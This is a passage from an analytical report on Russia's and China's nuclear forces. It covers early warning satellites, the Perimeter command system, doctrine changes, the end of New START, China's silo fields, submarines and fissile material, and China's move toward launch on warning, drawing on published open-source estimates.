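Satellites could add perhaps 20 minutes of warning by detecting the launch, but Russia has struggled to keep enough of them in orbit. Podvig's blog archive shows that it had lost all its early warning satellites by February 2015. It began launching a new type, Tundra, that November, and has launched six of a planned ten. Podvig counted three working satellites in March 2025 in *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025). In December he reported in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that only one might still be working, because the others had stopped making regular orbit corrections.

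A few days later he partly took this back in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). The older satellites had to hold precise positions because they looked for missiles against the background of space. Tundra satellites apparently look straight down at the Earth, so they can drift more and still work. Other observers had noticed that the four newest Tundra satellites all began shifting west around September 2025, which suggests a planned move, and that their radio signals looked normal. Podvig remained unsure. With four satellites Russia may be able to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but he thinks reliable detection would probably take the full constellation of ten.

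### Perimeter

Podvig finds the satellite problem less alarming than it sounds, because Russia relies on satellites less than the United States does. From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union mainly planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and he thinks Russia still uses the Soviet command system built for this.

When the warning system detects an attack, Russia's leaders can send a preliminary command that allows command posts to transmit a launch order later. The command posts then wait for the leaders to give that order. If they lose contact with the leaders and have firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Russian territory, they can issue the order themselves.

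Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is one of several ways to deliver the launch order. Its command missiles fly over the country and transmit the order by radio to silos, mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Any silo missiles that survived the attack would then launch without any action by their crews. Kristensen and colleagues identify the Sirena-M missiles at Yurya as backup transmitters of this kind that carry no nuclear warheads.

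In September 2026 three news outlets reported a major upgrade at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals that houses a command post able to withstand a direct nuclear strike. When many commentators announced the return of the Dead Hand, Podvig replied that Russia had never switched it off. Construction inside the mountain began in 1982, and the unit that runs the post went on combat duty in 2017.

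A retired general who worked on the upgrade wrote that the system can also run automatically, with no officer giving the final order. Podvig points out that this option existed in the 1980s, though the Soviet military did not use it then. He worries more about the earlier stage, when computers process the warning data and people decide whether to send the preliminary command. The Soviet rocket forces once sent that command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognized the error.

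Perimeter makes decapitation much less attractive, because killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. For the same reason, Russian leaders can wait if they receive an uncertain alarm. But the system can only launch weapons that have survived, so it depends on the mobile missiles and submarines.

### The published principles

Russia first published its nuclear deterrence policy in June 2020, according to Bugos's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (2020). Putin approved a revised version on November 19, 2024. The table compares the two in English. The 2020 text is *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), translated by CNA, an American research organization. The 2024 text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English version, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

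| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defenses, including in space | Listed as a danger | Listed as a danger, with anti-satellite weapons added |
| Reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | Nuclear use possible | Nuclear use possible |
| Attack on critical sites that would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Nuclear use possible | Nuclear use possible |
| Conventional attack | Nuclear use possible if the state's existence is in jeopardy | Nuclear use possible if there is a critical threat to the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus |
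| Mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border | Not listed | Nuclear use possible |
| Size of the nuclear force | "Minimally sufficient" | "Sufficient" |

Russia's nuclear doctrine lists missile defense among the dangers its nuclear forces are meant to counter, but not among the conditions for using them. Russia is therefore not threatening to attack because the United States is building Golden Dome.

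Both versions allow Russia to launch on warning. They do not require the incoming missiles to be nuclear, which Russia could hardly determine before they landed. They also do not commit Russia to launching on warning, so they are compatible with Podvig's view that it mainly plans to absorb an attack before retaliating.

The clause on nuclear forces and command sites also covers attacks with any kind of weapon, so Russia could claim the right to a nuclear response if American cruise missiles destroyed its early warning radars or command posts. But Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine hit the early warning radars at Armavir in 2024 or Russian bombers in 2025, so meeting one of the conditions does not make a nuclear response automatic.

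Most of the 2024 changes concern the war in Ukraine. Russia now treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, a description that fits Ukraine and its Western suppliers. The lower threshold for responding to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons also fits that war. Putin had previewed the main changes in September, after a review that *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) describes as yearlong. In a discussion published by the Russian International Affairs Council, Dmitri Trenin called the new text a response to the West's proxy war against Russia. Another participant, Oleg Krivolapov, thought that one newly listed danger, attempts to isolate part of Russia's territory, probably referred to Kaliningrad, the Russian region between Poland and Lithuania.

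The addition to Russia's revised doctrine that most clearly concerns American forces is the mention of anti-satellite weapons. The clause on mass air attacks could apply to Ukrainian drones or to an American strike with hundreds of cruise missiles. Russia also dropped the word "minimally" and a commitment to comply with arms control obligations, which makes a larger arsenal easier to justify. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the military has changed its plans.

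### After New START

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with another 100 launchers in reserve. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, which is one reason Kristensen and colleagues' count of 1,796 is above the limit. The two governments inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 10,000 notifications about their forces, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

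Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers. The State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024 but had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. The United States rejected Putin's offer to keep observing the limits for another year, and Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia indicated that it would stay within the limits for the time being, and in the spring Kristensen and colleagues thought it probably was. Outsiders can no longer check this with inspections or declared numbers. The two governments still have some contact. Podvig concludes that Russia notified the United States before the Bulava test in October, because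 American observation aircraft were there to watch it.

### How quickly Russia could add warheads

Without the treaty, Russia is free to upload, or add stored warheads to missiles and bombers already in service. In 2023, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that this could raise its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. They now count about 810 stored long-range warheads, enough for an increase of about 45 percent. The table uses their current numbers and their estimates of how long uploading would take.

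| Force | Deployed warheads | Stored warheads | Time to upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 200 | 386 | Hours or days |
| Submarines | 704 | 224 | Months |
| ICBMs | 892 | 200 | Several years |

Nearly half of the stored warheads are for bombers. Bombers are the quickest to arm, but they are easy to destroy because they sit at a few known airfields. Some of the ICBM warheads would have to go onto Voevoda missiles, which may no longer work.

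Podvig gives a lower estimate, with about 1,531 warheads deployed and 2,115 at full load, an increase of 38 percent. He leaves out the Voevodas because he thinks their silos are empty, arguing that Russia could not have stayed within New START with ten warheads on each missile. He also assumes that the mobile Yars missiles are already fully loaded, so 544 of the 584 additional warheads would go onto submarines. He calls his assumptions about the loads rather arbitrary, and different ones would move some of the increase to the ICBMs.

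Uploading the submarines would help retaliation most, since they can hide and the work would take only months. If Russia raised the load on its Borei submarines from four warheads per missile to six, a single submarine that survived a first strike would have 96 warheads instead of 64. Against the present 44 interceptors, on the same assumptions as before, 86 warheads would arrive instead of 54. The extra 32 are more than Russia's 12 Avangards and the Khabarovsk's six Poseidons could deliver together. Against 400 interceptors, arrivals would rise only from four to six. The extra warheads would also shorten the missiles' range and leave less room for decoys.

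The new weapons have taken far more time and money than uploading would, because Russia already has the warheads, missiles and submarines for uploading. Starchak (2026) reports in *For Putin, Increasing Russia's Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad's Modernization* that the plant that builds Sarmat received 18 billion rubles for the program in 2015 and was supposed to finish modernizing by 2019, but still has not. He thinks that deploying even 30 Sarmats could take about ten years. He also expects the Khabarovsk to have no Poseidons to carry for the next few years.

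Russia may see little urgency in uploading. The Insider argues that Russian planners have long cared more about survivability than total numbers, and that they never found New START's limits very constraining. Routine modernization is also increasing the number of warheads Russia can deploy. If it replaced all 78 of its single-warhead Topol-M missiles, both silo-based and truck-mounted, with Yars missiles carrying four each, it could deploy 234 more warheads.

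### Satellites as targets

Uploading warheads helps less against boost-phase interceptors in space, but the satellites carrying these interceptors would be vulnerable. They follow predictable paths, regularly pass within reach of Russian weapons, and depend on other satellites to find and track missiles. Russia could try to destroy or blind enough satellites to let its missiles through.

The Soviet Union kept an anti-satellite weapon, the IS system, in service from 1978 to 1993. It launched a satellite that used radar to approach its target and then exploded nearby. FPRI explains that the Soviet military wanted to be able to attack a small number of valuable American satellites. After President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defense in 1983, Moscow hurried to launch a test platform for an orbital laser. In 1987 the platform rotated 360 degrees instead of 180, fired its engine in the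 wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

Russia has a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions. Officially, it is meant to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think this may mean blinding spy satellites. If it works, it would help the missiles survive. Russian officers writing in the defense ministry's journal *Military Thought* have also proposed jamming satellites such as those in SpaceX's Starlink network, which Ukraine uses, and attacking their ground stations.

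None of these methods would work well against thousands of interceptors. If Russia shot down a few, others would move into their place within minutes. But a nuclear explosion in space could damage many satellites at once. Those nearby would fail immediately. The Earth's magnetic field would trap charged particles from the explosion, and these particles would wear out the electronics of many other satellites over weeks or months.

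In February 2024 the White House spokesman John Kirby said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it (remarks replayed in CSIS's *Nukes in Space*, 2025). That May a Pentagon official, John Plumb, told Congress that the concern was a nuclear weapon in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. Putin had already denied the allegation in February, saying that Russia had always opposed putting nuclear weapons in space.

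There is little public evidence of a Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia put a satellite into an unusually high orbit with strong natural radiation, possibly to test electronics for a weapon that would stay there for a long time. By April 2025 the satellite appeared to be spinning out of control. FPRI treats the satellite as part of a nuclear weapons program, but there is no public evidence that it carried a warhead.

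A nuclear anti-satellite weapon would be poorly suited to retaliation. The slower radiation damage to satellites would come too late to help missiles launched within the hour, and Russia would lose many of its own satellites. Setting the weapon off before a war could look like the start of a Russian first strike. It might still deter the United States from relying on a defense in space, and Golden Dome gives Russia more reason to develop such a weapon. New START's expiry also ended its ban on interfering with the satellites each side used to monitor the other's nuclear forces.

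On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They did not agree on any limits or a timetable, so Russia can still upload warheads to its missiles and the United States can still expand its defenses, as they could in February.

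## China's silos, mobile missiles and submarines

Russia can enlarge its deployed force by taking warheads out of storage. China started with so few warheads and long-range missiles that it has had to build most of its larger force from scratch. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), it had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, and has about 620 today. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

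These totals understate how much the threat to the United States has grown. If most of China's 2019 warheads could not reach the continental United States, then fewer than 145 could. China now has about 410 warheads for its ICBMs alone, although some are for missiles it has not yet deployed.

China would have to speed up production again to reach 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030. Its stockpile has grown by an average of about 47 warheads a year since 2019, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew by only about 20 in 2025, and the Pentagon has also reported slower production. Growing from 620 warheads in January 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030 would require an average of 76 a year.

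### How outsiders count Chinese warheads

China has never disclosed how many warheads it has, and satellites cannot photograph the inside of storage tunnels, so analysts start by counting launchers. Chinese missile bases follow standard layouts, and analysts estimate how many launchers a brigade has from the number and size of its garages. They then multiply the number of launchers by the number of warheads each missile probably carries. They check the result against American officials' statements and estimates of how much bomb material China has produced.

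The table shows estimates from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington.

| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs for the new desert silos | 320 | 150 |
| Truck-mounted ICBMs | 132 | 188 |
| DF-5, an older liquid-fuel ICBM in silos | 23 | 71 |
| DF-26, a regional missile on trucks | 300 | 100 |
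| Submarine missiles | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads in production for new launchers | | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

Several of these numbers depend on the FAS group's assumptions. The DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the group assumes that about a third of the launchers have a nuclear mission. It also assumes that each of 28 DF-41s, the largest truck-mounted missile, carries three warheads. If each carried only one, which would give it a longer range, the total would be 56 warheads lower.

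The silo fields are the biggest uncertainty in estimates of China's warheads. Everything else outsiders can observe adds up to about 460 warheads, while the Pentagon says China has a little over 600. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, many of them for missiles that China is still fielding. About a quarter of the best public estimate therefore depends on American intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Kristensen's group warns that governments and independent analysts can repeat one another's numbers.

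American forecasts of the Chinese arsenal have often been wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated a number in the low 200s. The agency's 2018 forecast was too low instead. In 2024 it said that China had far surpassed the growth it had expected, according to EurAsian Times' *Beijing Conducts ‘Largest Nuclear Expansion In Chinese History’ With Aim To Directly*. Estimates from outside government have varied even more. Arms Control Wonk's *Counting China’s bombs*, a collection of posts from the past twenty years, discusses one estimate of about 100 warheads and another of 3,000.

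The forecasts missed partly because they depended on decisions that Chinese leaders had not yet made or had not revealed. Zhang writes that in the 1980s China judged its force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped building missiles and producing bomb material. A forecaster in 1984 who assumed that production would continue would have overestimated the force. Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. A forecaster in 2018 could easily have missed that decision, because there were no silo fields for satellites to photograph until 2020.

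The current forecast could fail in the same way. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon took the growth rate from 2019 to 2023 and extended it to 2030. Extending that rate to 2035 gives 1,500 warheads, a figure the Pentagon published in 2022 and has since left out of its reports. Even 1,500 would be less than half the American stockpile.

The construction visible to satellites would leave China's stockpile slightly short of 1,000 warheads. One warhead in every desert silo would bring it to just under 800. China is also expanding its DF-5 force from 18 silos to 48, in mountains farther east. The 25 DF-5 silos not yet counted would add between 25 and 125 warheads, depending on how many each missile carried. To pass 1,000, China would also have to put several warheads on the missiles in the desert silos or deploy more mobile missiles and submarines.

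### The desert silo fields

China began building three fields of silos in its northern deserts in March 2020. Yumen, in Gansu province, has 120 silos. Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, has 110, and Yulin, near Ordos, has 90. The silos are about 3 km apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two. All three fields are deeper inside China than nearly all its other ICBM bases, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them.

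The silos are for a solid-fuel missile in the DF-31 family, probably the DF-31B, which carries a single warhead. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed a vehicle with a canister marked "DF-31BJ". The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo.

Analysts disagree about how many of the silos hold missiles. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100, about a third of them (Liang 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but they accept that it may have happened, since commercial satellites do not watch the silos continuously. The American government has better satellites and other sources, so the Pentagon may well be right, but it has not released its evidence.

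Construction continues at all three silo fields, and China may not have enough missiles for its launchers. The Pentagon counts 550 Chinese ICBM launchers, more than the FAS group does, but only 400 missiles. China is expanding its missile factories. CNN found that sites connected to missile production and the Rocket Force, the military branch that operates China's land-based missiles, had grown by about two million square meters since early 2020.

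In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption in the Rocket Force and the defense industry had left some Chinese silos with lids that would not open properly for a launch. Satellite images lend the report some support. In April and May 2024, crews put camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for loading a missile, but would have protected an open silo from the weather while workers repaired or replaced its lid. The Pentagon thinks China has probably repaired the silos, which would have made the force readier.

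The Chinese government has said almost nothing about the fields. When American officials said in 2022 that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear forces, the foreign ministry called this untrue. State television came closer to acknowledging the fields in a documentary in the summer of 2026. In it, Cui Daohu, an engineering officer of the Rocket Force, described building missile positions and called them the country's "strategic trump cards", according to RT en Español's *Cartas de triunfo estratégicas* (2026), which drew on a South China Morning Post report. He said the positions could withstand an attack and support a counterattack, and that new technology had sped up the work.

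The story spread in September. Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), a Croatian news report, said a source linked to the Chinese state had spoken publicly about the silo project for the first time. Večernji list's *FOTO Kina godinama šutjela o ovome, sada je prvi put progovorila* was more careful, writing that China had acknowledged the desert fields "almost openly". Even that may overstate what Cui said, because he did not name the missile, and RT en Español thought his description fitted silos for the DF-5, which are not in the desert fields. The reported interview does not show how many silos hold missiles.

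### Targeting 320 silos

An attacker would probably aim two warheads at each silo in case one failed. Attacking 320 silos would then take 640 warheads, or 36 percent of the roughly 1,770 that the United States deploys. About 100 of those are bombs for fighter aircraft in Europe, which would be little use against silos in western China. Without them, the share is 38 percent. The United States would also want warheads for the DF-5 silos and for China's mobile missiles, bomber bases and submarine ports, and would have to keep enough to deter Russia.

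An attacker that cannot tell which silos are empty has to target all of them. Suppose 100 of the 320 hold missiles. American planners could attack those 100 with 200 warheads, at two per silo, if they knew which ones they were. Otherwise they would need 640 warheads, 440 of which would be used on empty silos. An empty silo is much cheaper than one holding a nuclear-armed missile, which gives China a reason to dig more silos than it means to fill. The United States considered a similar scheme in the late 1970s, when the Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters.

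No public evidence shows that China intends to leave silos empty. It may simply have built silos faster than missiles. Using empty silos as decoys would also require China to hide its loading operations from American spy satellites, which is much harder than hiding them from commercial ones. If the Pentagon's figure of 100 comes from watching individual silos, American planners may already know where many of the missiles are. But that knowledge could go out of date whenever China filled another silo, so a president hoping to destroy the entire force could not safely ignore silos that were empty a month earlier.

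The main objection to the silo fields is that silos cannot move. Independent researchers found all three fields in 2021 using commercial satellite images, and the United States knows the position of every silo. If the United States fired two warheads at each of the 320 silos, and one in ten warheads failed to arrive while each of the others had a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, about 12 silos would survive. If only 100 of the silos held missiles, fewer than four missiles would survive on average, and American interceptors might stop nearly all of them.

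The silo fields therefore do little for China's second strike if the missiles stay in the ground during an attack. But they force an attacker to begin with hundreds of nuclear explosions, because conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them, and they use up warheads that the United States could otherwise fire at mobile missiles. The fields would be far more useful if China could launch on warning, and the Pentagon believes China is preparing to do so, with new early warning satellites and rapid-launch drills.

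### Missiles on trucks

CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* calls survivability the key to China's strategy of assured retaliation and says that for many years Chinese leaders saw their liquid-fuel missiles in silos as vulnerable. China responded by putting solid-fuel missiles on trucks. The original DF-31, which appeared in 2006, could not reach the continental United States, but the DF-31A can fly 11,200 km and reach most of it. The newer DF-31AG probably carries the same missile on a truck that handles rough ground better. China has about 104 launchers for the DF-31A and DF-31AG, and another 28 for the DF-41. In 2025 it also paraded a launcher labeled DF-61, which looked identical to the DF-41's.

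Missile trucks are easier to destroy than silos until they leave their bases. A DF-31A brigade now has 12 launchers, up from six. An attacker that caught all 12 in one garage complex could destroy them with one or two warheads, while destroying 12 silos would take 24. Once the trucks have dispersed, the attacker has to find each one. China has dug tunnels for them across large mountainous areas, and Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to destroy so many hidden launchers at once.

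That is probably true after China has dispersed the force in a crisis. It is less certain in a surprise attack, or if American tracking is better than outsiders know. The Rocket Force also prepares for losses among its crews by training soldiers in one another's jobs, so that a driver, for example, can launch the missile.

New construction around Hami suggests that China may base mobile missiles near its silos there. Reuters' *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (2026) describes more than 80 launch pads near the silo field, along with bunkers, communications sites and three octagonal installations. Some security scholars told Reuters that the complex looked designed to ensure that no American first strike could reliably prevent retaliation. If the pads are for truck-mounted missiles, American planners would have to watch or attack them as well as the 110 silos. But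 a missile parked in the open on a known pad is much easier to destroy than one in a silo, so the pads would help only if the launchers kept moving.

### Submarines

Submarines are usually the safest place for nuclear missiles, but China's are at a disadvantage because of their noise and location. China has six Type 094, or Jin-class, missile submarines, which carry 12 missiles each. By one estimate, the early boats are about 100 times as loud as the quietest Russian and American missile submarines. The two newest are probably quieter, and China is building more of them. Construction of the next class, the Type 096, was supposed to begin in the early 2020s but is late. Some experts expect it to be as quiet as Russia's Borei class, and American naval researchers told the Financial Times that Russia was helping China with the propulsion.

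All six submarines are based on Hainan Island, in the South China Sea, about 11,000 km from Seattle. Their new missile, the JL-3, has a range of roughly 10,000 km. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that it cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. The Defense Intelligence Agency disagrees, according to EurAsian Times, and may estimate a longer range for the missile.

China could send the submarines north to the Bohai Sea, a gulf almost surrounded by the Chinese coast. Chinese ships and aircraft could protect a submarine there much better than in the open ocean. But the Bohai is less than 20 meters deep on average, which leaves a large submarine little room to hide. From there the JL-3 could reach Seattle, about 8,600 km away, but not Washington, about 11,200 km away. To threaten Washington, a submarine would have to sail past northeastern Japan into the Pacific.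 The United States, Japan, Australia and Britain already try to track Chinese missile submarines as if they were carrying nuclear weapons on patrol.

The Pentagon says that China's ballistic missile submarines have kept up "near-continuous" patrols since 2021, but there are gaps. Satellite images from March 8, 2026, showed all six submarines in port, where they would have been exposed to a surprise attack. Four were at the Hainan base and two were at a shipyard on the Bohai.

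On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile that landed in the Pacific more than 7,200 km away. The FAS group believes that it was a JL-2, the JL-3's predecessor, and that China had never tested one to its full range. From waters near China, a JL-2 can reach Alaska, Hawaii and Guam but not the continental United States. The test showed that a submarine crew could launch the missile and that it could fly as far as analysts had assumed. It provided little evidence about the JL-3, which has probably replaced the JL-2 on all six submarines.

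### Updating Wu's model

Wu Riqiang found in a 2020 study that Chinese retaliation was far from assured, but the latest case he examined was a hypothetical American strike in 2010. That was ten years before work began on the silo fields and before the DF-41 and JL-3 missiles entered service.

Nearly every input to such a model has changed since 2010. China has many more missiles that can reach the United States, and many more of them are on trucks. Most use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before launch. The United States has more interceptors, and the new fuze has made its submarine warheads much more likely to destroy silos.

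The table is a rough update with today's force, not Wu's own calculation, and the survival rates for mobile missiles are invented. It assumes that two American warheads attack each silo with the success rates used above, that no DF-5s or submarines survive, that there are no decoys, and that all surviving missiles work. It also assumes that the defense performs as in the earlier tables, and it treats the average number of survivors as the actual number.

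| Desert silos with missiles | Mobile missiles that survive | Warheads left | Arrivals, 44 interceptors | Arrivals, 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 13 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 320 | 5% | 21 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 25% | 51 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 320 | 25% | 59 | 48 | 3.7 |

Against the present defense, China's retaliation depends mostly on its truck-mounted missiles. If a quarter of them survive, about 40 warheads get through even with two-thirds of the desert silos empty. That would be far more than enough to hit each of the ten cities in Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold for defeating damage limitation. If only one truck-mounted missile in twenty survives, filling the silos makes a large difference, because the extra missiles use up the interceptors.

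One submarine that survived within range could matter as much as the 220 extra silo missiles, because it would add 12 warheads and nearly all of them would get past a defense that had already run out of interceptors. Against 400 interceptors, all four versions of the Chinese force do badly, and decoys would help more than additional missiles. A Chinese planner who expects the American defense to grow therefore has reason to keep expanding the force, even though the present one would probably retaliate successfully after dispersing in a crisis.

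The table also assumes that the warheads are already on the missiles. In peacetime, nearly all of them are not.

### Limits on growth

Most modern warheads use both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this is potentially enough for about 1,000 warheads. China would need new material to build many more, and it reportedly stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s.

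China could resume producing plutonium for weapons with two fast-breeder reactors it is building at Xiapu, on the southeast coast. By some estimates, they could together produce more than 330 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 warheads if 2.9 tonnes is enough for 1,000. China says the reactors are for civilian use only, and other countries have had serious trouble running this type of reactor. The first of the two started at low power in 2023, but at the beginning of 2026 outsiders still could not tell whether it was generating electricity. China would also need to extract the plutonium from the used fuel, and it is building several plants that could do so.

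Uranium is less of a constraint. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, Zhang (2026) estimated the capacity of each Chinese enrichment plant from satellite images and Chinese publications. Total capacity should reach about 15.4 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment work) a year by the end of 2026, about double the 2020 level. Most of this is for power reactors, but Zhang thinks the weapons program is probably also a reason for the expansion. Zhang considers a plant at Emeishan the most likely source of new uranium for weapons.

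Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 200 separative work units. One percent of China's enrichment capacity could therefore produce about 770 kg a year, enough for some 55 warheads at 14 kg each. Zhang, in his study of the build-up, concludes that bomb material limits China less than many assume. That seems right for uranium, and for any arsenal up to about 1,000 warheads. Beyond that, a shortage of plutonium could still limit China until the new reactors and fuel plants are working.

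China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which limits how quickly it could use them. The warheads are kept in a hardened complex in the Qinling mountains, in central China, and in smaller regional stores, all controlled by the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Special units would move them by road and rail to the missile brigades. The roughly 34 warheads that Kristensen and Korda count as deployed may be on a few land-based missiles during exercises and perhaps on a submarine.

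If an attack came without warning, those few warheads would be almost all that China could fire. Kristensen and colleagues think that such an attack is unlikely and that a period of rising tension would give China time to arm its missiles. But moving hundreds of warheads in a crisis would take time, and the United States might detect the convoys and conclude that China was preparing to attack. Storing the warheads closer to the silos would reduce both problems. China finished two underground complexes at Hami in 2022 and 2023 and was still tunneling at Yumen in March 2026. Both sites could hold warheads, though nobody outside China has confirmed their purpose. The FAS group has found no such site at Yulin.

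China also has to trust the officers who would receive the warheads. In July 2023 Xi removed the commander of the Rocket Force, its political commissar and several other senior officers after a corruption investigation. He replaced the top two with generals from the navy and the air force. In October he removed the defense minister, Li Shangfu, whose job would have included approving purchases of nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies concluded that corruption had weakened confidence in the military's abilities, particularly the Rocket Force's.

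If the purge led to the repair of the silo lids, it may have made the missiles more reliable. It has probably also made Xi less willing to let the Rocket Force hold nuclear warheads in peacetime, as Kristensen and colleagues argue. As long as the warheads remain in storage, China cannot launch a nuclear counterattack from the new silos at short notice, however many of them contain missiles.

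## China's move toward launch on warning

For half a century after its first nuclear test in 1964, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. It stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security estimates that separate storage delays retaliation by hours or possibly days. China also had little use for early warning. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) explains that learning of an attack a few minutes sooner changed nothing if retaliation came after the enemy's warheads had landed.

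Separate storage is also a strong safeguard. A crew without warheads cannot start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever its screens show.

If China waits until after an attack to retaliate, it can use only what survives. Besides missiles, it would need warheads, crews to mount them, a usable road or railway between the warheads and the missiles, and someone to give the order. An attack that spared half the launchers but buried the entrances to the warhead stores could still prevent retaliation. According to CSIS, China expanded its underground shelters in the mid-1980s and sped up the work after seeing American precision weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Rocket Force crews also practice launching in radioactive conditions.

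Analysts have pieced together how China would prepare its missiles in a crisis, which Kristensen and colleagues describe as four levels of readiness followed by two orders. The lowest level is the everyday one. At the second, bases speed up launch preparations, and at the third, they bring crews and air defenses to maximum readiness. At the highest, designated base commanders may launch once a formal order arrives from the Central Military Commission. A preparatory order then gives crews a launch time and sends mobile units to their launch sites, and the formal order to fire follows. This sequence suits a crisis that builds over days, but a surprise attack could be over before China reached the second level.

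### What "early warning counterstrike" requires

Launch on warning, called "early warning counterstrike" in Chinese, would let China fire before an incoming attack landed. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's main research academy, endorses the idea. According to the translation quoted in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), China may launch after "truly ascertaining" that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles at it and before they explode. This requires satellites, radars, a fast chain of command, and ready-to-fire missiles with warheads on or very near them.

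Infrared satellites would detect an attack first. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) cites reports that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large radars on Chinese territory would then confirm the attack and track the warheads. Chinese reports put the radars' range at about 4,000 km, enough for roughly ten minutes' warning of an ICBM.

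The table combines these figures with flight times of 30 minutes for an ICBM and 15 minutes for a submarine-launched missile. All times are approximate and count from the enemy's launch.

| | ICBM | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alert reaches the command center | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Radar can confirm the attack | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Warheads land | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

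If China acted on its satellites alone, it would have about 26 minutes to respond to an ICBM attack and 11 minutes for submarine-launched missiles. If it waited for radar, it would have about ten minutes in either case, or somewhat more for silos far behind the radars. In that time, officers would have to reach Xi, explain what the sensors showed, get his decision and send the order, and crews would have to launch the missiles. That could leave Xi only a couple of minutes to decide.

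### How much of the system exists

The evidence is strongest for the sensors. According to Gorgoń, the Pentagon counted at least one Chinese early warning satellite in 2019 and at least three in 2022. The Pentagon reported that China probably added two more in 2024 and early 2025, from which Kristensen and colleagues infer a likely total of five. Cheng still counts three. China describes the satellites as tests of communications technology.

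China has also built at least seven large warning radars at six sites since 2009, according to a study Gorgoń cites by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, two American specialists on the Chinese military. Gorgoń warns that a network of only three satellites could lose its ability to detect launches if one failed or was destroyed. A network of five would be more resilient, though still small.

Midcourse missile defense needs the same satellites and radars, so these sensors do not prove that China intends to launch on warning. The analyst Alex Richter argues that China is building them partly for missile defense, according to Asia Times.

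Much less is known about the chain of command. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist, claimed that units had cut their reaction times "from days and hours to minutes". In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, the branch that had run the warning radars. This probably gave the Central Military Commission more direct control of the warning system. Neither the claim nor the reorganization shows how quickly Xi could receive an alert and decide.

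There is better evidence that crews can fire quickly. In December 2024 the Rocket Force launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training center into western China, and Liang notes that the Pentagon had reported a similar test in September 2023. Launching on warning would require such rapid launches, because an attack on a silo field would threaten every missile there within minutes. But crews in a planned test know roughly when the order will come.

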